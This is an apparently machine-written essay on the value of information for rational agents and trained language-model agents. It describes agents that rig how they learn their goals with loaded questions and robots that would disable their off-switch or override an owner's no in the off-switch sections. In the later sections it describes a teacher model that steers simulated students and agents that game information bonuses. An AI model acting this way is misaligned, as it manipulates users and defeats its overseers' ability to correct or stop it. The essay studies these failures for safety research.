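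Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler case. You are 99% sure that a wall is red, but it might be a white wall under red light, which would look the same. Suppose seeing the wall gives you the evidence that it is red, even if the light has fooled you. You can then be certain in advance that looking will raise your confidence to 100%. You would now refuse a bet that wins 1 if the wall is red and loses 200 if it is white, but you would accept it after looking. By your present beliefs, accepting it would lose you 1.01 on average.

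The obvious reply is that your evidence is only that the wall looks red, so your confidence stays at 99% and looking does no harm. Das argues that this is a real problem for anyone who thinks we can have evidence about the world and not just about appearances. In a second case, you can be sure that your confidence will rise even though none of the evidence you receive is false.

Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with a weaker rule that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. Suppose a computer can read the clock exactly and place your bet for you. You could tell it to bet on odd when the hand is at an odd number and on even otherwise, and gain 40 cents every time without seeing the clock. You could also tell it not to bet, so having these extra options can't leave you worse off.

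Looking first is usually good advice because it is usually a way to carry out such a plan. It fails with the clock because a glance leads you to follow a different plan from the one you would have picked beforehand. The smoker's problem is similar, since a plan to refuse in either case would make it safe to find out.

The weaker rule doesn't help the seller, though. If the buyer knew that a computer would accept 60 only for a bad asset, they would withdraw the offer, just as if the seller had looked in person. Making an act depend on the answer can hurt an agent when someone else knows about the dependence.

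### Other rules of choice

Some agents avoid free evidence because they don't maximise expected utility. The clearest examples are people who care about risk in ways expected utility doesn't allow. Suppose a lottery will draw a number from 1 to 100. You can have a million dollars for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing if the number is 1, five million if it is from 2 to 11, and one million if it is higher. Many people take the certain million.

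Now suppose you can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay a million. If it isn't, you choose between a certain one million and a 10 in 11 chance of five million, and you might well prefer the gamble. Looking would then lead you to take the gamble you now reject, so you would rather not be told.

Ahmed and Salow observe that someone could charge such a person a dollar for withholding the information. Defenders of these preferences reply that the certain million was never available to someone who looked first, because of how they would then choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose risk-weighted theory permits such choices, also argues that for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the risk of being misled by true evidence can outweigh the benefits of learning.

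Agents that won't settle on a single probability can have the same problem. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes two urns that hold ten balls each. Ten of the twenty balls are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and somebody draws a ball from it. A bet wins 3 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is white.

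Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly 50%, however the balls are divided, so the bet is worth 1 and the agent should take it. Once the agent knows the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%. If it judges every option by its worst case, it then refuses the bet and gets nothing. It would therefore pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning the urn. The hidden coin hedged the bet, much as Raiffa's coin does, and seeing the result removes that hedge.

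Bradley and Steele think a rational agent shouldn't be required to pay for ignorance, because it could ignore unhelpful evidence. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes only options that another option dominates. They proved that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it may still allow the agent to do so. If uncertain beliefs of this kind are reasonable, Good's conclusion can't hold in full.

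### Why these agents still ignore static

None of this gives an agent a reason to watch the noisy television. Good's theorem requires a convex value curve, but the result about static requires only that the agent update correctly, so that watching leaves its relevant beliefs unchanged. The agent then values its options as before, whether it judges them by expected utility, by the worst case or with extra caution about risk.

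An agent that judges options by their worst case may still use a random pattern to choose between two bets, as Raiffa suggested, but then the pattern affects its payoff. Other people can also make watching worthwhile. If a predictor puts money in a box for anyone she expects to look out of the window, an evidential agent will look, whatever the weather. It would be just as willing to do something else if she rewarded that instead.

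An agent can sometimes gain by forgetting and relearning something, but only because of what happens while it is ignorant. Suppose a dealer sells one asset a week on the same terms as the original seller. The dealer earns 5 more a week by having a clerk lock away the inspection report until after the sale than by inspecting openly. The dealer may read the reports afterwards if they are useful for the accounts, but reading one, forgetting it and reading it again earns nothing more, because the 5 came from the buyer's higher offer.

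## Agents that are still learning what to value

P1 assumes that the agent's utility is fixed. But nobody can write down everything a person wants, so designers often let an agent learn its goal from people's answers and choices. If the agent acts while it learns, it can influence which goal it learns, and some goals are much easier to achieve than others.

Suppose an agent has two possible goals, and its owner is equally likely to want either. The agent can score 10 on goal 1 but only 2 on goal 2, and working on one does nothing for the other. It can ask an honest question, which the owner answers truthfully, or a loaded one, to which the owner always answers "goal 1". The agent is designed to adopt whichever goal the owner names. The honest question therefore leads to a score of 10 or 2, an average of 6, while the loaded question always leads to 10, so the agent asks the loaded question.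 The owner gets nothing when they wanted goal 2, and so averages 5 instead of 6.

### When the goal is a fact

The temptation disappears if the agent treats its goal as a fact to be discovered, such as what the owner wants, and the answer as evidence about that fact. The owner answers the loaded question the same way whatever they want, so the agent still believes goal 1 has a 50% chance of being right. Its best option is then to work on goal 1 for an expected value of 5, while the honest question still gives 6.

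| What the agent asks | Expected score if the answer sets the goal | Expected score if the answer is evidence about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The honest question | 6 | 6 |
| The loaded question | 10 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, the goal is part of the state of the world. Each act has a fixed payoff in each state, so P1 holds again and Good's theorem applies. The honest question is worth 1, and the loaded question, which is a garbling of it, is worth 0.

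*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this using causal influence diagrams. If a signal can affect the payoff only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the signal is to make it more informative. An agent that treats its goal as a fact might therefore reword a loaded question to make it honest, but would gain nothing by making an honest question loaded.

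### Refusing to ask and asking for show

An agent whose goal depends on its programmers' answer may also avoid asking them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it foresees that its programmers, if asked, will say cake is right. If it asks, it will value only cakes and score 1 for baking one. It doesn't ask, because it then still gives deaths half weight and scores 1.5 for causing three. An agent that treated the goal as a fact would not need to ask, because knowing what the programmers would say is already evidence.

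Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, tested agents that are still learning what to value on a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money, worth 10 if its goal is to be a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The agent's father stands one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east, and the first parent it asks decides its goal. They compared this agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not anyone asked her. Both agents knew how likely each answer was.

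| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

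In the top row, the agent walks over to hear an answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only once it hears the answer. Going straight to the money would have been better by 0.4 whichever goal was right. In the middle row, the agent avoids an answer it also already knows and takes money that is no use to a doctor.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a good learning process should have. Let h be a complete record of what the agent did and saw, μ the environment it is in, and P(R | h) the probability that the process gives to a reward function R after h. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed P(R | μ) satisfies

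P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

for every record. The agent then learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in.

The process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy π, and if this also holds from every later point onwards. With two goals, the agent can't change the probability that it expects to give to each. The loaded question is a case of rigging, because it raises the expected probability of goal 1 from 50% to 100%.

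Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable. Whatever an agent does, its beliefs about its environment average out to its prior, so its beliefs about a goal that depends only on the environment do too. Unriggability directly requires beliefs about the goal to average out this way, a condition Armstrong had earlier called "conservation of expected ethics".

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every record, though the counterpart may need a larger set of environments. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the counterpart's reward functions can be strange. In one solution for parents whose answers are independent, the reward function for the environment where both would say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker's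 reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

Unriggability prevents the waste in the top row of the table. An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse than some alternative on every goal it might end up with. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the possible goals would make the agent choose such a plan.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that it will want white to win is 50%, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

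Here the agent changes how its goal is connected to another fact, which side it plays, without changing the average. Armstrong's earlier paper proposed a stronger condition that rules this out. For every fact f and every action, the agent's expected later belief about its goal, given f, must equal its present belief given f. The chess game fails this condition because the probability that the agent will want white to win, given that it plays white, is 1 or 0 depending on what it chose. Armstrong warns that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

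An agent that meets the condition looks for information about its values only to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect anything, it would gain nothing by learning them. A designer who wants the agent to learn more eagerly might add a bonus for becoming sure of its values, but the agent could then have a reason to avoid anyone likely to contradict what it had already heard.

### Two ways to remove the temptation

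Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write in the envelope itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal. The comparison agent on the grid used this method. But the designer must define the counterfactual precisely in advance, and a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

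The other way is to compensate the agent for changes of goal. When its utility changes from u to v, Armstrong's design subtracts the v it can now expect and adds the u it would have expected without the change. In the example, the agent's expected score is 5 if it asks nothing, 10 − 10 + 5 or 2 − 2 + 5 after the honest question, and 10 − 10 + 5 after the loaded one. These all equal 5, which removes the agent's incentive to load the question but also its incentive to ask an honest one. The agent would also sacrifice anything it expected to value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

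### The off-switch game

Treating the goal as a fact may also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing the utility U that the person would get from some action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

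A person who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action only if U isn't negative. The robot therefore compares

E[max(U, 0)] with max(E[U], 0)

and by Jensen's inequality waiting is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the argument "exactly analogous" to the theorem about the value of information, since the person's choice is evidence about the goal.

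*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, who helped design the off-switch game. A robot is considering booking an expensive hotel, and believes that its owner's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the robot asks first, the owner approves 60% of the time, with an average utility of 30, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the robot still has a reason to ask, but a very small one.

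A robot gains by letting a person decide whether to switch it off only if the person's choice depends on what they want. If they pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Neth shows that even a small risk of error can outweigh the benefit of asking. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε. For the confident robot, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so it books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. For the less confident robot, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so it keeps asking until ε reaches about 31%.

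Neth also points out that deferring to someone differs from learning from them, because a robot that defers cannot ignore the answer. With an error rate of 2%, the confident robot would book even after hearing the owner say no. By Good's theorem, it loses nothing by hearing the answer, but it would prefer not to have to obey it.

An agent may also fail to defer because it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an assistant has code that will delete some files. The owner knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. If they can't share this information, always asking gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code written for the new system and runs code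 for the old system without asking, because new code can crash the old system, while old code does little harm on the new one. Giving the assistant less information doesn't reliably fix this, because in some games it then defers less.

### Whether the agent would keep its uncertainty

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to stay uncertain. Suppose the less confident robot could learn the owner's exact utility from old travel records. It would then book in the same cases as a perfectly reliable owner. Before reading the records, it would expect a payoff of 18 from doing this, the same as from asking. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once if the robot hasn't read the records, but adds nothing once it has. If it deleted what it had learned and asked instead, it would expect at most the same 18, so it has no more reason to manufacture ignorance about its goal than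 about anything else.

The main objection to relying on uncertainty for safety is that deference ends once the agent has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of the person's utility defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. They also acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. If the owner answers wrongly 5% of the time, for instance, asking is worth 16.7 and disabling the switch to read the records is worth 18, so the robot would disable the switch.

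If the robot has learned the right goal, ignoring a mistaken order does its owner no harm. But it might have started with a bad prior, perhaps one that ruled out what the owner wants. More evidence might then only make it confident in the wrong goal, and it would treat the owner's attempts to stop it as mistakes. Neth argues that writing a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as writing the preferences themselves, which is the problem the off-switch game was supposed to avoid.

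Designers can't easily fix this by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the robot more reason to wait for the person's decision but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't help either, because the person's decision would then not be evidence about the goal, and the robot would have no reason to wait for it.

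Uncertainty about what to value helps only while it lasts, but an agent without it may be harder to stop. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human isn't fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that in practice, most agents treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges that others disagree.

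### Refining values

People also revise their values by thinking about them more carefully, often when nobody else knows the answer. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask whether an agent should expect to gain by reflecting on its values before it acts. They model reflection as dividing an act into more specific versions. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first each sees only a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. After some thought, they realise the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly the rind, so both can have nearly everything they want.

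Their central assumption is that the agent's present valuation of an act equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection:

U_now(A) = E[U_later(A)]

This is another form of the averaging condition. It rules out reflection that the agent expects to make an act look better, such as talking to a flatterer, much as unriggability rules out the loaded question.

Suppose an agent values sharing something at 6. It expects reflection to reveal two ways of sharing, one worth 10 and the other 2, but it doesn't yet know which is which. If it shares without thinking, it is equally likely to get either. If it thinks first, it can choose the one worth 10. London and Mohseni proved that refining the best available act has a strictly positive expected value, provided reflection is free and the agent thinks the versions might differ in value.

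The value rises from 6 to 10 because the agent can now choose between the two versions, whose average is still 6. The agent hasn't replaced its goal with an easier one, as it did in the similar rise from the loaded question. Being able to choose relaxes P2, which held the set of acts fixed, so the result can be stronger than Good's theorem, which guarantees only that free information does no expected harm. If the agent couldn't control which version happened, reflection would help only if it led the agent to prefer a different act.

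Noise is still worthless in this setting. Dividing "share the orange" into sharing it after a coin lands heads and sharing it after tails gives two versions with the same value, so the agent gains nothing. It also gains nothing by blurring its values in order to clarify them again. London and Mohseni show that when reflection has a cost and each round is worth less than the one before, the agent should stop once the next round's cost exceeds its expected benefit.

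They also extend the argument to situations with other people, where an agent can sometimes gain by staying ignorant. In a bargaining game like the one over the orange, both sides expect to gain from refinement if they might care about different parts. If their interests are perfectly complementary, both payoffs can double. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, refinement raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium, although one player could still be worse off. That result doesn't cover games such as chess and poker, where the players know their interests will stay opposed however carefully they describe their moves. The proof also assumes that refinement doesn't tend to move the two players' payoffs in opposite directions, and that the players share beliefs about what it might reveal.

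## What trained language agents do when paid for information

Users often give language models incomplete requests, such as asking for a flight without giving a date, so researchers train the models to ask questions, search and read documents. Some of this training rewards a model only for completing the task, and some adds a bonus for gaining information. Any such bonus violates P1, so the theory predicts that a model may ask questions for their own sake or arrange the answers it gets.

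In a common training method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InfoPO* that this was common early in training. Depending on the model and benchmark, all the attempts had the same outcome in between 31% and 81% of groups.

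*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model with 3 billion parameters had to choose documents to read and then answer a question. When the model was rewarded only for its answers, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.252 to 0.430 within 50 training steps. By then, 21% of its answers still broke the required format, which carried a fixed penalty of −2, and that share then rose sharply. By step 150, every attempt earned −2, so the model had no better attempt to learn from. Adding a bonus for useful reading kept the scores different between attempts, and F1 reached 0.518. But training compared attempts in groups of only two, which made ties unusually likely, and Dou suggests that other bonuses might have worked as long as they varied between attempts.

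In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models to look up facts. Both groups found that a bonus helped.

| Task and measure | Without an information bonus | With one |
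|---|---|---|
| Helping simulated users, average score (Kong and colleagues) | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| Reading documents, final F1 (Dou) | 0 | 0.518 |
| Twenty Questions, games won (Auzina and colleagues) | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| Looking up facts, accuracy (Hu and colleagues) | 29.9% | 34.6% |

The first row compares InfoPO with the best rival method on the same 7-billion-parameter model. In all four cases, the model with the bonus also kept its task reward. The bonuses measure different things, and some are easier to inflate than others.

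### Changing a decision and improving it

InfoPO rewards an agent when a reply affects what it does next. The training program takes the agent's next action and compares how likely the agent was to produce it after the real reply and after a placeholder, "No information found." The reward is

r = (1/L) Σₖ [log π(yₖ | h, o, y₁…yₖ₋₁) − log π(yₖ | h, ∅, y₁…yₖ₋₁)]

where y₁ to y_L are the tokens, or word fragments, of the next action. The history is h, the reply is o, the placeholder is ∅, and π is the probability the model gives to each token. If a user says they want to fly on Thursday, the agent becomes much more likely to search for Thursday flights, so it earns a reward for having asked.

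Kong and colleagues analysed an idealised version of this reward, which averages over the replies the user might have given instead of using a placeholder. They proved that its expected value equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They also proved that an agent needs a minimum amount of this information to succeed. If a user has one of 16 equally likely wishes, an agent that identifies the right one 90% of the time must collect at least 3.1 bits.

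An agent can collect this information without making better decisions. In the running example, the agent gets 9 by playing safe. Suppose it instead tosses a coin and takes A on heads and C on tails. The toss determines its action, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the agent's expected payoff falls to 5. An observation has value only if it can change the agent's action, but that change can also be for the worse.

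An agent could therefore earn this bonus by reacting to noise. If it copied random digits from a screen into its next message, those digits would be far more likely with the screen than without it. The agent would also earn nothing for a reply that becomes useful several turns later but doesn't affect its next action.

When Kong and colleagues removed the task reward and trained on the bonus alone, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.455 to 0.312, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.481 to 0.319. Compared with their scores before any training, the larger model was slightly better (up from 0.267) and the smaller one slightly worse (down from 0.326). These small differences mean little, partly because one of the scores behind the 0.312 must be wrong. The reported results have 34% of programs passing every test, but programs passing only 28.5% of tests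 on average, which is impossible.

InfoPO uses a gate that reduces the bonus's weight when the attempts in a group have different outcomes. The bonus therefore matters most when the attempts all earn the same task reward.

To see whether the gate was needed, Kong and colleagues checked whether the agent was exploiting the information reward by asking broad questions. A question such as "Could you tell me more?" may draw a long reply that changes the agent's next action without supplying the detail it needs. They counted the broad questions and the requests for something specific, such as an order number, among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

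| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions among the highest-reward turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic open questions among the highest-reward turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more on average than specific ones (0.272 versus 0.241), and responses were about a third longer. The 7-billion-parameter model's task score fell to 0.400, slightly below the best method with no information bonus. Performance also dropped with the gate in place when the bonus was too large. This is a mild form of the predicted exploit, since the agent asked more but did worse on the task.

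With the gate, the bonus mostly went to useful behaviour. On the hardest benchmark, useful actions received an average bonus of 0.380, compared with 0.017 for empty, repeated or invalid ones. One likely reason is that an agent also learning a task reacts mainly to replies relevant to it.

### Rewarding belief in the right answer

Dou's bonus depends on whether reading a document makes the correct answer seem more likely. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the probability of the correct answer y* before and after the agent reads document eₜ:

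rₜ = log p(y* | q, e₁…eₜ) − log p(y* | q, e₁…eₜ₋₁)

where q is the question. Suppose three documents raise the probability from 5% to 10%, then to 40%, and finally to 80%. The agent earns 1, 2 and 1 bits, for a total of 4, which is what it would have earned from a single document that raised the probability from 5% to 80%. The rewards telescope, so the agent earns nothing for rereading a document if the probability stays the same, and it loses reward if the probability falls.

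This limits repetition but doesn't rule it out. In one of Dou's examples, an agent was asked what government position an actress had held. It read the same document twice, found nothing about a position, and answered "Actress". The cancellation is also inexact in practice, because training rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

Hu and colleagues began with a reward for falling entropy, which they proved also telescopes. Their program samples several answers from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups. But entropy also falls when a model becomes confidently wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a misleading web page lowers the model's belief in the correct one from 50% to 10%. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so it would receive a reward of 0.53 bits for being misled. A reward based on the probability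 of the correct answer would instead penalize it by 2.3 bits.

For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, these two rewards are equal on average. But Hu and colleagues note that language models don't update perfectly, so they based the training reward on the correct answer. This reward is in effect the log score, which rewards forecasters for reporting honestly.

The paper's final reward doesn't telescope, because it compares the model's belief after each search with its belief given no facts. The reward is averaged over the searches, so an agent can't collect more just by searching more often, but it could raise the average by repeating its best search. If two searches bring gains of 1 and 3, the average is 2, and repeating the second would raise it to about 2.3. The paper doesn't report this behaviour, and the responses of the model trained with the bonus were about 30% shorter than those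 of the model trained without it.

Accuracy was highest, at 34.6%, with a bonus weight of 0.6. A weight of 0.8 gave 30.4%, hardly better than no bonus, and a weight of 1 gave 32.0%. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

Another difficulty is that some facts are useful only together. One of their questions is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. One document contains the band's name, Buzzcocks, and another contains the place it formed, Bolton. Together, the documents increased the model's belief in the right answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. Dou's method credits each turn only with its own gain, so it might give too little credit for finding the band's name first.

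Auzina and colleagues reward an agent when its own probability for the secret word rises, but don't penalize it when that probability falls. As with any reward that counts only gains, an agent could earn more by becoming less sure and then recovering. It could also earn more by starting out less sure, and one advantage of using a frozen model like Dou's is that it avoids this second problem.

Neither exploit appeared in the results. Both groups of agents were penalized for repeating questions, but those with the bonus stopped sooner, so the bonus at least didn't make repetition worse. Training collapsed when the bonus was weighted too heavily.

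All three methods need the correct answer during training. They can use solved problems to teach a model to look for evidence, but they can't reward it for investigating a question nobody has answered. Once training ends, the model no longer receives the bonus.

### A teacher that steers its students

A user's preferences are harder to check than a band's home town. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. A second model read each conversation and estimated which the student preferred. The teacher received a bonus based on this estimate, as well as a reward for teaching quality, which was scored without regard to the student's preference.

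In one version, the teacher earned the bonus when the estimate became more accurate, and it learned to ask about the student's preference in the first turn. In another, it earned the bonus when the second model was certain, whether or not the estimate was correct, and it learned to steer its students.

In an example conversation, a student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning too and suggests experiments. The student then agrees that they learn best by doing. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was trying to convince the second model that every student was the same type.

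They used another language model as a judge to compare these teachers with one that had no bonus. The table shows how often the judge preferred the teacher with the bonus.

| What earned the bonus | Adapting to students who like stories | Adapting to students who like hands-on activities | General quality of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate estimate | 94% | 56.5% | 40% |
| A more certain estimate | 0.5% | 96% | 65% |

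The steering teacher did almost perfectly with students who already wanted hands-on activities and failed with nearly all the others. Yet when the judge considered only the general quality of the conversation, it preferred this teacher to both the one with no bonus and the one with the accuracy bonus. So a reward for pleasant, clear teaching would not have revealed the problem.

The teacher was in effect asking the loaded question from the example of an agent with two possible goals, since it got much the same answer whatever the student wanted. The bonus wasn't the only cause, because Wan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the teacher without one. They attribute this to the teaching reward, which doesn't take preferences into account.

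Rewarding accuracy discourages steering because the researchers assigned each student's preference and so know the right answer. With real people, a designer might have to ask what they prefer. If that happened after the lesson, a teacher that had talked a student into a new preference would appear to have been right.

Wan and colleagues also found that the teacher learned to prolong conversations when the accuracy bonus rewarded it at every turn for an accurate estimate. Rewarding only improvements in the estimate avoided this, because further turns brought no extra reward once the estimate was accurate.

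### What outcome rewards can fail to teach

An agent rewarded only for outcomes has no reason to ask questions for their own sake, but it may also fail to learn that questions are useful. In the running example, the 95% signal is worth 0.5 to an agent that acts on it. An agent that always plays safe gets 9 whether or not it looks at the signal, so its reward can't train it to look. Because it rarely looks, it gets little practice at using what it sees.

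Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in trained language models and called it information self-locking (*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*). In one task, a model questioned a simulated patient and then chose a diagnosis. Its reward rose during training, but its questions didn't reveal more new facts.

The model's poor use of answers may have been hiding the value of good questions. To test this, researchers kept the questions and answers the same but had stronger systems interpret them. Informative questions were then much more strongly linked to high reward.

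They also replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the model's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training, but only from 61 to 55.5 after training. Training improved the model's diagnoses overall but roughly halved how much the replies contributed. The model had learned to rely more on the notes it received at the start, and it changed its diagnosis less often.

Zou and colleagues proved, under several assumptions, that an agent poor at both asking questions and using the answers can stay that way for a long time, because its weakness at each slows its improvement at the other.

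The proposed remedy is to mark each question by whether it drew out new information, then move credit within the conversation from the unhelpful questions to the helpful ones. The adjustments sum to zero, so the agent can't increase its total credit by asking more. This method raised the diagnosis score from 50.5 to 57.25. Adding a mark for whether each answer moved the model towards the correct diagnosis raised it to 61.25.

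In a task about learning a user's preferences, using both kinds of marks raised the score from 18 to 80. But when the researchers reversed each mark at random half the time, so that the marks carried no information, the score still rose to 30. So some of the improvement may be due to chance or to the extra variation in training, much as Dou suggested for a different method.

Outcome rewards can also encourage guessing. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, describe a game in which an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. When two cups remain, an agent that guesses gets the full reward half the time. Lifting another cup first gets a higher reward on average, but a model that learns from individual games also gets full credit for its lucky guesses. On average, training on outcomes alone made their models less accurate than before training.

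In their alternative, the simulator calculates the exact probability of each possible answer from what the agent has seen. It then scores the agent's action against the choices of an ideal decision-maker with the same evidence. With two cups left, lifting another scores about 0 and guessing scores about −7, even if the guess is right. The value of information is only a guide here, and the agent earns nothing for gaining bits, so it has no reason to keep lifting cups once it knows where the object is.

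The new reward improved accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks. On those benchmarks, trained agents waited for enough evidence before answering in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% before training. However, each step was about as informative as before, so the agents had learned when to stop looking without getting better at choosing where to look. The method also needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and calculate what each action would reveal.

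### When better evidence leads to worse choices

Only an agent that updates by Bayes' rule is guaranteed never to gain from garbled evidence. A language model that misreads its evidence may make better decisions when that evidence is garbled.

Suppose an agent in the running example changes its belief 1.5 times as much as it should. The 80% signal moves its belief from 50% to 95%, so it gives up the safe option, which yields 9, and gets 8 on average. If a messenger garbles the signal until it is right only 60% of the time, the agent's belief moves only to 65%. It then keeps the safe option and gets 9, a gain of 1 from the garbling.

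By Blackwell's theorem, ranking signals by their value for decisions is equivalent to ranking them by whether one is a garbling of the other. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, proved that when an agent systematically distorts the Bayesian answer, this equivalence holds only if its updating rule is "divisible", meaning that the agent converts its belief to a different scale, applies Bayes' rule there and converts the result back.

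An agent with a divisible rule reaches the same belief whether its evidence arrives all at once or in pieces, but the overreacting agent doesn't. If it considers two conflicting 80% signals together, they cancel and it stays at 50%. If it considers them one at a time, the first takes it to 95% and the second brings it back only to 76%.

So for most non-Bayesian agents, a designer can't assume that removing noise from a source will improve decisions. The overreacting agent changes its belief by 1.5 times the correct amount, but it still ignores pure static because the correct change is zero. A language model that is swayed by irrelevant text would lack even that protection against noise.

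### Simulated users and small models

Simulated users make some exploits detectable. Wan and colleagues could tell that their teacher was steering students because they had assigned the students' preferences themselves. But the simulated students went along with the teacher very readily. Real students might object or change their minds for good, and the experiment can't show how often either would happen.

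A simulated user's mistakes can also affect the results. Kong and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. When they tested the same agent with the stronger GPT-4.1 as the user, its score on the hardest benchmark rose from 0.173 to 0.215. The weaker simulated user therefore probably caused some of the agent's earlier failures.

Most of the agents had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Experiments on models this small can show that a bonus helps or that an exploit is possible, but they are weak evidence that a stronger model, which may be better at finding exploits, won't find one. A stronger model might also need the bonus less because it already uses answers well. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.621 on Kong and colleagues' benchmarks without this training, compared with 0.481 for their best trained model.

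These experiments also gave the agents few chances to make themselves ignorant. Sin and colleagues, for example, showed every agent its full history of actions and observations at each turn, so none could gain by forgetting what was under a cup and lifting it again.
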